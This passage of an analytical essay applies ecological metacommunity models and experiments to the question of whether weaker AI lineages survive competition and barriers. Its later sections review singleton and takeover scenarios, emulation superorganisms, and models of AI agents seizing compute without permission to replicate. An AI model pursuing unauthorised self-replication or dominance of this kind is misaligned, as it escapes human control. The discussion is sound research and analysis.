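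Leibold and colleagues sort theories of metacommunities into four accounts. Patch dynamics treats all patches as alike and explains survival by local extinction and recolonisation, as in competition–colonization models. In species sorting, patches differ and each species ends up where conditions suit it, because individuals move often enough to find those places but too rarely to change the numbers there much. In the mass-effects account, patches also differ, but so many individuals move that arrivals and departures change local numbers. The neutral account assumes that species don't differ in any way that matters, so their shares drift at random and, unless new species appear, all but one eventually disappear.

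Thompson, Guzman and colleagues (2020) argue in *A process‐based metacommunity framework linking local and regional scale community ecology* that the field has to move beyond such separate types and better account for interactions between species within each community. The formula 1 − m/s shows how one type can gradually become another. When m is tiny compared with s, the local lineage has almost the whole patch, as in species sorting. As m grows, so does the outsiders' share, and the patch shifts toward mass effects.

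In the example with a local share of 75 per cent, the other 25 per cent belongs to a lineage that is losing there. Ecologists call such a population a sink because it would die out without arrivals from a source, a place where births exceed deaths and the surplus leaves. Source–sink dynamics can sustain a lineage in a market where it is losing, whether it is strong or weak globally.

A sink can hold a larger population than its source, so a lineage's biggest market may not be one where it is competitive. Pulliam pointed out in 1988 that if the source has a large surplus and each individual in the sink falls only slightly short of replacing itself, most of the population may live in the sink. Suppose that 100 organisations use a lineage at home, where it does well, and that its developer signs up 40 organisations abroad every year. If 10 per cent of the foreign users leave each year and nobody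 else joins, their number settles at 40/0.1, or 400. Four-fifths of the lineage's users are then in markets where it can't sustain itself. If the developer stopped recruiting, half of the foreign users would be gone in about seven years.

A source can also send out too many individuals. In Amarasekare and Nisbet's model, individuals that emigrate are lost to the patch they leave, so a species can drain its own refuge. When the stronger species cannot enter the refuge, this happens only if the weaker one emigrates faster than it grows at home and is also far inferior in the shared patch. The danger is greater when the stronger species is present everywhere and merely does worse in one patch. If the weaker species, when rare, would grow at rate g in its good patch and shrink at rate d in the bad one, and d is larger than g, it survives only if its emigration rate is below

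g·d/(d − g)

With g = 0.2 and d = 1, the limit is 0.25. Above it, the species disappears from both patches, including the one where it is the better competitor. If g is larger than d, the species survives any amount of movement.

This danger depends on how a lineage disperses. Copying weights to another country leaves the original in place, so an open-weight lineage doesn't weaken itself at home by spreading. A lineage served remotely can weaken itself this way when chips are scarce, because a chip answering a foreign user can't serve a domestic one at the same time. A developer as short of chips as Moonshot was after launching Kimi K3 could lose ground at home by expanding abroad. Either kind of lineage can still lose its home patch to outsiders if m exceeds s.

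### What more movement does to diversity

In a source–sink model of many species that Nicolas Mouquet and Michel Loreau published in 2003, the number of species within each community was highest at an intermediate level of dispersal, while the number in the whole region fell as dispersal increased.

Mouquet, Matthiessen and colleagues (2011), in *Extinction Debt in Source-Sink Metacommunities*, simulated a modified version of that model with 20 species in 20 communities, each with its own competitive ranking. They varied the proportion of offspring that left their community from none to all, and how evenly the species' strengths balanced out across the region. They repeated this for 2,000 random metacommunities. The number of species per community rose and then fell as dispersal increased, except when the species were perfectly balanced. When all offspring left, one species remained.

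As movement between communities increases, it first adds species to each one, because immigrants maintain sink populations that would otherwise die out. With much more movement, each species encounters conditions across the whole region, and its survival depends on its average performance there. Suzuki's *From species sorting to mass effects* calls this second process regional competition and notes that it excludes many species that are the best somewhere but weaker on average.

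The balance across the region is also fragile. In the following example, adapted from Mouquet and colleagues, three lineages compete in three markets of equal size. The scores are invented, and a higher score means a better competitor.

| Lineage | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Average of all three | Average without market 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
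| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Each lineage is best in one market, and all three have the same average across the markets. If market 2 disappears, A loses the only market where it was best. B also then has a higher average than C across the two remaining markets. If users and models move freely enough between those markets, B can displace C even in market 3, where C is still better.

In the simulations, Mouquet and colleagues removed 4 of the 20 communities at random and counted the extinctions. Some species disappeared because they had lost their source, and others, like C, disappeared more slowly because the balance had changed. With high dispersal and well-balanced species, the total loss reached as many as 15 species. The less competitive species suffered most, which is the opposite of the result in the competition–colonization model. So whether a weaker AI lineage gains or loses when a market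 closes depends on why it was surviving.

Local and regional effects also differ in a model that includes food webs. *Increased dispersal explains increasing local diversity with global biodiversity* (Fagan, 2023) simulates an archipelago that receives species from a mainland. More dispersal between the islands raised the number of species on each island but reduced the total for the archipelago, because species found on only one or a few islands died out. In the AI equivalent, users in most countries would have more models to choose from, but the world would have fewer lineages, and those used in a single country would disappear first. More choice within each country is therefore poor evidence that weak lineages are surviving worldwide.

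How much movement is too much depends on how much the patches differ. *Consequences of varying regional heterogeneity in source–sink metacommunities* modeled competition for resources, varying both dispersal and the differences in resource supply between communities. The effect of each depended on the other, and both local and regional species numbers were highest when the differences were intermediate. Bigger differences between national AI markets would therefore not necessarily mean more surviving lineages.

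### What to measure for AI

Whether a barrier will save a local AI lineage depends on how leaky the barrier is, whether conditions inside it favour that lineage, and, if they don't, whether it delays competitors long enough for the local developer to catch up.

Copied weights and remote service need separate measures of the leak. For remote service, the count should include people who reach a blocked provider through an intermediary. For weights, the number of organisations inside the border that start using an outside lineage each year would be a better measure than downloads. Their reasons should also be recorded, because only some of these adoptions belong in m.

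The local advantage is harder to measure, but changes in market share give a first estimate. If an outside lineage goes from 5 to 20 per cent of a patch in a year, the ratio of its share to the rest grows by a factor of 4.75, which suggests a growth advantage of about 1.6 per year. That figure is too high if much of the increase came through the leak. Counting how many organisations with access to both lineages switch in each direction would better separate the local advantage from the leak. In a small patch, a few large customers can also move the shares by chance, as in the neutral account, so one year's change there is weak evidence of an advantage.

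If the local lineage turns out to have the advantage, the outcome depends on how m compares with s. If the outsider has it, the outcome depends on how long the local developer needs to catch up. The delay calculation assumed that the stronger lineage's advantage stays constant. Suppose instead that it starts at s = 2 and falls linearly to zero over T years as the local developer improves. The ratio of the newcomer's share to the local share then grows by a factor of e^T, rather than the e^(2T) that a constant advantage would produce. If further arrivals are negligible, the local lineage is left with the following shares.

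| Years needed to catch up | Local share if the newcomer started with 1% | Local share if it started with 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 99% |
| 4 | 64% | 95% |
| 6 | 20% | 71% |
| 8 | 3% | 25% |

A better barrier greatly helps a developer that needs four to eight years to catch up, but hardly helps one that can do so within two. Reducing the newcomer's foothold to a tenth added little more than a year of delay when its advantage was permanent. If the advantage is temporary, the same reduction can determine which lineage holds most of the patch once the two are equally good.

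But barriers can also make it take longer for the local lineage to catch up. They can make distillation harder or cut off access to computing power abroad, and a developer without strong rivals at home may feel less pressure to improve. If a stricter barrier cut the newcomer's starting share from 1 to 0.1 per cent but lengthened the catch-up time from four years to eight, the local lineage would end up with 25 per cent of the patch instead of 64.

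## What has been argued about copying, distance and concentration in AI populations

The discussion so far has covered only competition for patches. A developer with a large lead might also use that lead to stop rivals from catching up, and a border that keeps out software may not prevent this. Some writers on the long-term future expect the world to end up under a single authority. Others expect a few lineages of copied minds to do most of the work. A lineage could do most of the world's work without anyone ruling through it, so the two predictions need separate treatment.

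### A single authority

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation. A singleton might be a world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, partly because people have organised themselves on ever larger scales, from hunter-gatherer bands to international institutions. He also thinks that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to keep others from catching up, especially in technologies that matter for its security.

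The definition of a singleton depends on distance. Several singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect one another, but a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. By that standard, no two places on Earth are far apart. The argument therefore depends on whether the leader can act against a rival. Doing so does not require copying weights into the rival's country or serving customers there. A country that blocks the leader's models may still be vulnerable to sabotage, the loss of its chip supply or military force.

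One of Bostrom's routes to a singleton needs no movement. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values or goals, he would count them together as one agency. Lineages that rival developers trained in isolation could in principle converge in this way and behave alike, even if a border kept them separate.

### Copyable minds in one hardware market

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives a more economic argument that one kind of mind will outnumber the rest. It concerns emulations, software that mimics a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. An emulation is as easy to copy as any other file. As long as it earns more than the rent on its computer, somebody can profit by starting another copy. The extra copies raise rents and lower wages until an emulation earns just enough to cover its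 rent. At that point, Shulman argues, even a modest advantage in productivity lets a new lineage outbid the others for hardware.

If a copy of lineage A does work worth $1.05 an hour and a copy of lineage B does work worth $1.00 on the same machine, competition among people running A pushes the rent up to $1.05, and every copy of B loses five cents an hour. A 5 per cent advantage is therefore enough to remove B entirely. In the patch model, B could survive by spreading faster than c₁²/e, but spreading faster does not help here because B's copies still earn less than their rent.

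The argument depends on either lineage being able to rent any computer at the same price. If national rules reduce A's output by a tenth in B's home country, A can pay only about 95 cents an hour there, so B keeps the hardware. In this example, any handicap above about 5 per cent would let B keep it. Small differences in quality therefore lead to exclusion only in a fairly uniform hardware market, and they matter much less where rules or incompatible chips divide the market.

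Shulman answers that such rules reduce a country's output and that it will come under pressure to drop them. He considers economies that double within weeks, where a country with a major growth advantage quickly gains economic and military dominance. Other countries might then abandon their rules, or the leader might disarm them. If one country's economy doubles every four weeks and an equally large rival's every five, the first is about six times as large after a year. The pressure would be far weaker at the growth rates that countries have experienced so far. With doubling times of 20 and 25 years, the difference after a year is less than 1 per cent.

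The paper is about emulated people, but in the abstract of a seminar titled *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) applies the idea of cheap copying to intelligent software in general. The open hardware market is probably the weakest assumption for today's models. Large developers reserve many of the best processors for themselves, so a rival with a slightly better model can't simply outbid them.

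Shulman mainly discusses how copies of the same mind treat one another, while the outbidding argument is about rival lineages. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group could try a training method on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Some of the methods it found would work only on its own members, and Shulman expects these to give it a cumulative advantage. Methods that work on any mind could also help rivals if they leaked. How long a weaker developer needs to catch up may depend on which kind of method is more common.

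### Clans, specialists and delay

In his reply *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson agrees that copying favours some concentration. He expects that all workers doing a certain range of tasks may be copies of one intensively trained emulation. But he sees no reason for this to grow into a worldwide organisation. Teams and firms usually share values more closely than nations do, and parts of a large system may develop different values as they adapt to local circumstances. In his view, property rights, contracts and trade can provide most of the gains from coordination more easily.

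Hanson also argues that copies adapted to different jobs may be hard to merge back into one mind. The single mind that is best on average may be much worse at each job than that job's specialist. Jobs here are analogous to habitat patches that favour different species.

Whether this helps weaker lineages depends on where the specialists come from. If developers can adapt the leading model to every job, all the specialists descend from the same weights and belong to one lineage, as Qwen's many derivatives do. In that case, Hanson's objection counts against a single coordinated agent, but one lineage still does nearly all the jobs. Rivals benefit only in jobs where adapting their weights works better than adapting the leader's.

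In Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* (2016), a few heavily copied clans dominate the economy. A clan is made up of the copies of one original person, so it is roughly equivalent to a lineage. Location still matters in that world because messages take time to travel. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back. To a mind running a thousand times faster than a human one, that would feel like 100 seconds, so it would have good reason to work with others nearby.

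Delay of this kind hinders remote service, but a clan can avoid it by placing a copy in every city, which leaves no room for rivals. Delay would protect a weaker clan only in a city where the stronger one could not obtain hardware or permission to run.

### States that keep their own lineages

Shulman's paper also describes a case in which lineages persist, although he uses it for another purpose. He imagines two states that distrust each other, each with a government staffed by copies from its own lineage. Neither would want officials that the other had trained. Each lineage would survive because its government chose to keep it, even if the other state's weights were easy to copy.

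The argument implies protection for a lineage only where the state chooses which model is used. Ministries and armed forces might use a domestic model while most private companies use a foreign one, unless the government funds or requires domestic AI more widely. If the domestic model is much worse, Shulman's point about international competition applies to the state itself.

He doesn't expect the two states to remain fully independent either. He suggests they could enforce a treaty on dangerous technology through joint inspection teams of copies from both lineages. Extending the scheme to many states could produce a global singleton, a single top-level authority under which every participating lineage survives.

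### Ecological models of AI populations

Several authors applied the language of ecology to AI in 2026, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) uses a model's ecology to mean the mix of tasks in its training, which has no spatial component. Geist and colleagues mention neither space nor dispersal in the abstract that introduces their three risk indicators.

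Lo and Zhao define an AI population as a sum of instances, the fixed amounts of compute described earlier. A lineage consists of instances that share a heritable policy, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way. A shared training recipe can define a lineage, so two models may belong to the same one even if neither descends from the other's weights. Their model has no spatial structure, so a lineage cannot escape a shock, such as an interruption of the energy supply, by having instances elsewhere.

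In their model, the type with the higher long-run growth rate eventually outnumbers a slower one by any given factor. But a lineage can lose share while it expands, as it can in a region where the number of patches is growing. Suppose two lineages start at the same size and grow at continuous rates of 5 and 3 per cent per generation. After 230 generations the slower one makes up only 1 per cent of the total, but it is about a thousand times its original size, and it would have to shrink only if the hardware ran out.

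Selection can also take a long time when the growth advantage is small. Lo and Zhao simulated AI populations after human controls on their replication had ended. In three cases, populations took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come close to the mix of behaviour that selection favoured. Even if a generation lasts only three months, that is at least 150 years. The simulated types differed in how much they helped humans, so these figures are not a forecast for competition between commercial models.

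Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model AI agents that gain access to computing resources without permission and use them to run more agents. They define an AI population as a set of active AI systems. A new system joins only when it can contribute to later attempts to add more, so copying weights onto a server is not enough. This is close to the ecological distinction between dispersal and establishment. *The Next Ecology* also treats hardware as an obstacle, since running a frontier model takes a cluster worth about a million dollars.

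In each round of Crawley and Tanaka's model, the population loses a fraction μ of its members. With probability p a joint attempt to expand succeeds, and the population then gains an average of κ new members for each existing one. It grows if

p > μ/κ

When agents work alone, their chance of success doesn't depend on how many there are, so the size of the population makes no difference. When they share discoveries, p rises with their number, N:

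p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)·(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the probability of success at a tested size N₀, and β measures how much the agents gain from working together. A small population can then die out in conditions where a larger one would grow, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. In one of the paper's examples, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time but must succeed 20 per cent of the time for the population to grow. With β = 0.035, the population must reach about 463 agents before it can sustain itself.

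The model has one population and does not include rival lineages, resource limits or space, but it can still be used to work out the effect of a barrier. With the same numbers, a population of 600 agents that can all cooperate would grow. If a barrier split them into two groups of 300 that could not communicate, both groups would shrink and die out.

An ordinary AI lineage doesn't depend on break-ins, but it may face a similar threshold if its developer needs a minimum income to train the next release. A small protected market could then bring in enough money to keep the current model in use but not enough to pay for a successor.

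None of these arguments and equations settles whether distance lets a weaker AI lineage survive. Bostrom, Shulman and Hanson are mainly concerned with who holds power and how copies cooperate. Lo and Zhao, and Crawley and Tanaka, provide population equations that leave out location. There is therefore little published basis for an answer, and much of the reasoning is inferred from ecology, including the claims that company networks and national markets behave like patches, that the threshold for survival by speed applies to them, and that a lineage with a home advantage would keep a stable share. One commenter on *The Next Ecology* asked what aspects of AI an ecological theory is supposed to explain. The survival of weaker lineages is a reasonable candidate, but the models would first need rates of adoption and replacement from real organisations.

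### Survival without influence

A minor lineage can persist for decades without limiting what the dominant one does. Bostrom says that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. He adds that a superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that people would hardly notice it in daily life. People using a minor lineage might then believe they were independent until they tried something the singleton did not allow.

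Size is a poor measure of influence, however. A singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, so one small rival capable of serious retaliation could rule out a singleton.

An example from Shulman suggests how copying could weaken this kind of deterrence. Either of two powers could destroy the other by striking first with weapons of mass destruction, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Individuals who care about their own survival would regard that as a disaster. A superorganism could replace its lost members from saved copies as it built new hardware, and the losses would matter no more to it than routine deletion. A refuge that relied on deterrence against such an opponent would have to threaten something harder to replace than copies, such as chip factories or power stations.

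Even a refuge without any influence may be useful later. Bostrom points out that when one state goes badly wrong in a world of many, others can overtake it or intervene, people can leave, and foreign technology can arrive. More successful societies also offer a model for reform. These remedies would disappear under a bad singleton, although he thinks a good one might maintain different societies and regional diversity as a precaution. Similarly, a refuge can be a source for recolonisation. If governments had to withdraw the dominant AI lineage because of a dangerous flaw, an independent lineage might replace it much sooner than one built from nothing.

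But a lineage can take over from the dominant one only if there is hardware for it outside the refuge. A lineage that had served 1 per cent of users would suddenly need far more chips, and software written for its own chips might not run well on others. It must also be free of the flaw that made the dominant lineage fail, which is less certain if its developer trained it on that lineage's answers.

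An archive can keep a lineage's weights on a disk for years, so preserving them doesn't require a refuge. Unlike most animal lineages, an AI lineage can disappear from use and still come back. But active use also keeps together the engineers who know how to run and improve the lineage, the hardware that suits it and the customers who pay for both. The longer people would take to rebuild these, the more a refuge adds to an archive.

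A separate lineage can also give its owner a means of defence that a rival doesn't control. In Shulman's inspection scheme, copies from each lineage watch for violations of the treaty, and every member of a team has its own way to alert the outside world. A state without its own lineage would have to trust inspectors copied from the other side. A somewhat weaker model might still do this job, but its independence would be of little use if it were too weak to recognise a violation.

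Inspection also lets copies of a foreign lineage into the territory that a barrier was supposed to protect. Shulman would limit the inspectors to short public messages, to prevent hidden codes, and regularly reset them to a saved state. Each side could then admit the other's copies with less fear that they would take its secrets home.

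## Experiments with living communities and self-copying programs

Biologists have tested some of the patch models' predictions by letting organisms compete in sets of small containers and controlling how the organisms move between containers. These experiments can cover dozens of generations in a few weeks, and researchers can repeat them with a single rate changed, which nobody can do with national AI markets. The results mostly agree with the theory, but they also show that chance can remove a competitor that should have survived, and that some organisms speed up when they meet competition. One project from the 1990s came closer to AI by releasing self-copying programs onto a network of real computers.

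### Bacteria in plates of 96 wells

Livingston, Matias and colleagues (2012), in *Competition-colonization dynamics in experimental bacterial metacommunities*, recreated the competition–colonization model with two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, using the 96 small wells of a plastic plate as patches. The competitor strain eliminated the colonizer strain from every well that both reached, so the colonizer could persist only in wells that the competitor did not reach.

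At the start, each strain had 48 wells to itself. Every day for up to ten days, the team estimated how many cells of each strain were on the whole plate, mixed a pool to match, diluted it and put some into every well of a new plate with fresh food. Diluting one strain more than the other slowed its spread. The team therefore imposed the tradeoff itself, and it tried 14 combinations of rates on three plates each.

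Because every patch starts empty each day, the condition for survival differs from the one in the basic patch model. Let R₁ be the number of cells that each well occupied by the competitor contributes, on average, to the next plate. The cells land at random, so the competitor settles at a share P₁ of the wells, where

P₁ = 1 − e^(−R₁·P₁)

A colonizer cell succeeds only in a well that the competitor misses, and a share 1 − P₁ of the wells fits that description. The colonizer therefore survives if

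R₂ > 1/(1 − P₁)

In the basic model, this threshold contained the square of 1 − P₁ because the stronger competitor could take over a patch after the weaker one had settled there. In the plates, if the stronger competitor misses a well, the weaker one is safe there until the next transfer.

The rates in the following example are invented. They show what happens when an obstacle slows both strains by the same proportion.

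| Cut in both rates | Competitor's rate | Share of wells it holds | Rate the colonizer must exceed | Colonizer's rate | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 99% | 143 | 20 | Competitor only |
| 70% | 1.5 | 58% | 2.4 | 6 | Both |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0% | 1 | 2 | Colonizer only |

The real plates mostly behaved as the model predicted. The colonizer soon died out when the tradeoff was weak or absent, and the competitor did when it was strong. Both strains disappeared when both rates were very low. The strains coexisted most often when the tradeoff was moderate.

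Coexistence was the least reliable prediction. In half of the plates where both strains should have survived, one died out (the colonizer in four plates, the competitor in two). Simulations suggested that the small number of wells could not fully explain these losses. Livingston and colleagues attribute them to day-to-day variation in how many cells reached the new plate, caused partly by small errors in estimating densities and diluting the bacteria. Adoption of AI models probably varies much more than that from year to year, so a lineage that barely exceeds the threshold may not last long.

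In a second experiment, the team imitated habitat loss by cutting the amount of bacteria they put into each well by 70 or 90 per cent, as if the patches had become harder to reach, rather than by removing wells. They did this for one combination of rates that had allowed both strains to persist and one that had quickly eliminated the colonizer. As predicted, the 70 per cent cut helped both strains to persist, while the 90 per cent cut eliminated the competitor. These changes happened over several transfers.

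An obstacle that slows every AI lineage equally is the opposite of making copying easier. It could save a weaker lineage from a stronger one, but only if the weaker one was already faster.

The competitor produced about nine times as many cells per well as the weaker strain, so plates with a more even mix of the two tended to produce fewer cells in total. Diversity accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation in output between plates. If one AI lineage were far better than the rest, a region that kept using weaker ones might likewise get less work done.

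Livingston and colleagues call their experiment an implementation of the model's dynamics rather than a test of the mechanisms behind them. The wells were identical, and the researchers decided how many cells of each strain to move. To prevent evolution, they grew the bacteria for each transfer from frozen stock instead of taking them from the previous plate. The results support the model's arithmetic, but they can't show whether AI lineages spread at the required rates. The experiment had no equivalent of customers who choose between lineages or developers who redesign them. Emptying every patch every day also gave the weaker competitor more openings than it would find among companies, which rarely drop all their models at once.

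### Whether strong competitors are really slower

The two bacteria had a tradeoff only because the experimenters imposed one. *Explaining Species Diversity By Linking Local and Large Scale Processes* (Cadotte, 2006) looked for a natural tradeoff between colonisation and competition among 13 species of protozoa and rotifers, microscopic organisms that live in still water. Cadotte measured colonisation by putting each species into one of five connected bottles and timing how long it took to reach the rest. To measure competition, he kept all 78 possible pairs in jars for eight weeks and recorded which species survived and which eliminated their partners.

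The two fastest species reached every bottle within a week. The slowest, the rotifer *Philodina*, needed more than five weeks on average but was the strongest competitor. Across all 13 species, the correlation between the rankings for speed and competitive strength was −0.735, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. There were exceptions, such as *Paramecium aurelia*, which both spread faster than *Uronema* and competed better.

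These species came from ponds, other laboratories and a commercial supplier, and they had lived apart in culture for at least 1,000 generations. Cadotte therefore thinks the tradeoff reflects lasting limits on each species rather than recent competition among them. He noticed that the good colonisers seemed to swim faster and for longer, while the good competitors seemed to use food more thoroughly. As with the tradeoff in plants, the finding matters for AI only if a similar limit applies to developers.

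A tradeoff also does little to help the faster species unless some patches become empty. When Cadotte kept the 13 species in connected bottles for 50 days without emptying any, the best colonisers eventually lost out. In another experiment, he replaced randomly chosen bottles with new ones containing only food and bacteria. The more often he did this over eight weeks, the fewer species each bottle held on average. But the total number of species across all the bottles was highest when he replaced them at an intermediate frequency.

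Emptying some patches helped weaker competitors, as in the patch model. If the same held for AI, a region could keep more lineages even though the typical organisation used fewer. But any species could colonise a new bottle, whereas an organisation that starts again may return to its old supplier.

### What happened with more movement

The 50-day experiment mainly tested the effect of movement. In some sets of five bottles, silicone plugs blocked the tubes. In the others, clamps on the tubes opened for an hour every other day or stayed open all the time. The tubes connected each bottle to all the others in the "global" layout and only to its two neighbours in the "local" layout. Some sets began with all 13 species in every bottle, while in others each bottle began with its own random selection of seven.

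By the end, the average bottle held five to seven species and the average set of five bottles held seven to eleven, depending on the treatment. Constant movement reduced the number of species within bottles and across the set. A little movement gave the highest number per bottle, but only if the bottles had started different. If every bottle had started with all 13 species, the amount of movement made no clear difference to the number of species per bottle.

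Sets of bottles that started with different species in each bottle also kept more species overall, and some differences between bottles lasted even when movement was frequent. The AI lineages each country starts with may therefore matter for a long time, even if copying is easy.

Copied weights can reach a distant data centre as easily as a nearby one, so they spread much as organisms did in the global layout. Over the whole 50 days, that layout kept relatively few species, both per bottle and overall. By the last day, though, layout alone no longer had a clear effect.

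Even with constant movement, no single species took over. The treatment with the fewest species still had about seven of the 13 after 50 to 100 generations. In the simulations by Mouquet and colleagues, only one species remained when all offspring left their community. More of the pond species probably survived because they don't all depend on the same food. Some eat other protozoa as well as bacteria, and some can get energy from light. AI lineages that serve different kinds of customers might also survive without any barrier between them.

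In a separate experiment, Cadotte and two co-authors used sets of three jars and ten species. Every three and a half days they took 0.6 millilitres from each jar, mixed the samples and shared them out again. Jars without this exchange had about 36 per cent fewer species, but the exchange again made no detectable difference to the total number of species across the three jars.

A predator, the large protozoan *Stentor coeruleus*, had a much bigger effect. Sets of jars without it held more than twice as many species as those with it. The predator cut the number of prey species to about two, whether or not the experimenters moved organisms between jars. A dominant developer or state that could act against minor AI lineages in every country would be more like this predator than like an ordinary competitor.

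None of these experiments tested a barrier like a national border. In the 50-day experiment, every bottle contained the same food, so no species had a home advantage based on local conditions. The clamps also held back all species equally, while export controls and procurement rules usually target particular developers.

### Competitors that speed up

In the patch models, each competitor colonises at a fixed rate. Jeganmohan, Tucker and Cadotte (2014), in *Colonization Rates in a Metacommunity Altered by Competition*, tested that assumption with four microscopic species in rows of six connected bottles. They timed how long each species took to reach the last bottle, first alone and then with competitors.

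Two of the four species arrived significantly sooner when competitors were present. *Colpidium*, a fast coloniser and weak competitor, arrived sooner with one rival species present but not with three. *Philodina*, the slowest of the four and a strong competitor, arrived sooner with three. The other two species showed no significant change. The team had expected only the natural colonisers to respond, so the *Philodina* result surprised them, although it comes from only six sets of bottles.

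The experiment doesn't explain why the two species sped up. *Colpidium* may have been fleeing its rival *Blepharisma*, which can eat it, and *Philodina* may have reacted to waste from the other species. Each run ended as soon as the required species appeared in samples from every bottle, so the timings are better evidence of arrival than of lasting establishment.

The finding matters because small changes in speed can decide which lineage survives in the patch model. In the example with rates of 2 and 6, the weaker lineage needs a rate above 4. If competition raises the stronger lineage's rate from 2 to 2.5, the threshold rises to 6.25 and the weaker lineage disappears, unless its own rate also rises above 6.25.

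An AI developer that is losing customers can respond deliberately by cutting its prices, signing up more hosts or releasing its weights. It may therefore spread at different speeds in contested and uncontested markets, so a rate measured before a rival arrives may be a poor guide to its rate afterwards.

### Beetles and the size of a foothold

Experiments with insects suggest that a leaky barrier may sometimes protect a weaker competitor better than the earlier calculations implied. *Competition and coexistence in competitive metapopulations* (Bonsall, 2009) studied two species of bean beetle, *Callosobruchus maculatus* and *C. chinensis*, in sets of connected patches. When the beetles could move freely, the weaker species died out in every patch. Bonsall attributes this more to the processes that drove it extinct than to slowness in reaching new patches.

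The two species coexisted when their movement was restricted. Bonsall attributes this to a tradeoff between colonising and competing, and to Allee effects, which make small populations fail. An Allee effect could help by keeping the stronger species from establishing itself in a patch when only a few immigrants arrive.

In the earlier calculation for a leaky barrier, a newcomer with a growth advantage s grew from any foothold, however small. Suppose instead that its advantage is s·(q − A), where q is its share of the patch. It then loses ground whenever its share is below A, perhaps because too few local engineers know how to use it. With a fraction m of local users switching each year because of the leak,

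dq/dt = s·(q − A)·q·(1 − q) + m·(1 − q)

The newcomer starts with none of the patch, and it never takes over if the leak m is less than s·A²/4. With s = 2 and A = 10 per cent, that limit is 0.5 per cent a year. A leak of 0.1 per cent a year leaves the newcomer stuck at about half a per cent of the patch. Without the Allee effect, the same leak gave it half of the patch in less than four years.

Whether AI lineages face such a threshold probably depends on how they are sold. A model that customers reach through an existing cloud account needs hardly any local support, but one that requires local staff, special chips and approval from a regulator might fail if it has only a few customers.

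Competitors could also divide a region simply because each reached a different patch first. *Tribolium* beetles did not maintain such a division in a two-patch experiment. *When can competition and dispersal lead to checkerboard distributions?* combined that experiment with a model. In the model, competitors stayed in separate patches only if they moved little, grew slowly and competed strongly. A split in which two AI lineages each hold half of the world's countries only because they arrived there first would therefore be fragile if both can expand quickly.

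Hausch, Fox and Vamosi (2017), in *Coevolution of competing Callosobruchus species does not stabilize coexistence*, tested whether evolving together makes it easier for rivals to coexist, as it might if they became less alike. They reared the same two bean beetle species that Bonsall studied, either together or apart, on a mixture of beans and lentils. After four, eight and twelve generations, they tested whether each species could invade a population of the other. Cases in which both could invade were no more common after the species had evolved together than after they had evolved apart. *C. chinensis* became better at invading over the generations whether it had been reared with its rival or apart from it, but *C. maculatus* did not.

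Unlike beetles, a developer can plan how to differ from a rival. It can look for customers whom the leading lineage serves badly, which would help both lineages survive. It can also imitate the leader, which makes the two compete more directly.

### Programs on a network of computers

A self-copying program, like AI weights but unlike a beetle or a bacterium, can stay intact where it is while a copy travels. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) wanted to release such programs onto thousands of connected computers, where they would evolve by natural selection using spare processing time. He hoped they would diversify rapidly, as animals did in the Cambrian explosion more than 500 million years ago. In *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase*, Ray (1996) described programs that would move freely between volunteers' computers.

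The early tests were much smaller. Between November 1996 and January 1997, the software, called Tierra, ran three times for a few days on about 140 computers in Japan, the United States and Europe. It went to sleep for ten minutes whenever somebody touched the keyboard or mouse. During one 48-hour period, 37 per cent of the speed readings came from computers where Tierra was asleep, and any program that moved to such a computer died. The available processing time therefore differed between patches and changed with users' habits.

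The starting program could, in principle, take account of this. It had ten "cells", parts of the program that ran in parallel (Ray and Hart, 1999, *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*). Two copied the program, while the other eight collected data on other computers and compared them to recommend where to send the copy.

In the first tests, evolution removed this ability. The programs stopped comparing computers and worked through the list of addresses, and some of their descendants chose addresses at random. Perhaps copying used so few resources that losing many copies was less wasteful than choosing destinations well. *Evolution of Complexity*, a later account by Ray, reports a different outcome. The cells that collected data had divided their work between two types, which raised the number of cell types in the program from two to three.

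Ray wanted to evolve more complex programs, so he judged success by the number of cell types. His results therefore don't show whether a slower-copying lineage could survive on computers that its rivals seldom reached. In the original version of Tierra, which had no network, a few hundred programs shared sixty thousand bytes of memory, and evolution always eventually stopped. Nobody selected programs for usefulness in either version, and the volunteers supplied the hardware for free.

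The tests show that software can arrive on a computer without becoming established there, even when it copies itself without human help. They also suggest that a lineage can withstand many failed arrivals when each copy takes very few resources to make. The programs in the original Tierra had fewer than 100 bytes of code each. Kimi K3's weights are more than 15 billion times as large. An AI lineage would waste a lot of resources if it spread by sending these weights to random computers and lost more than a third of the copies.

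## What it costs to move a model and to run it

Copying Kimi K3 to another computer costs very little compared with running it there. Its weights are 2.8 trillion numbers (parameters), which Moonshot AI stores in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack, which ran the model the day after its release, measured the files at 1,560.94 gigabytes. The difference probably comes from scaling factors and parts of the model that need more precision.

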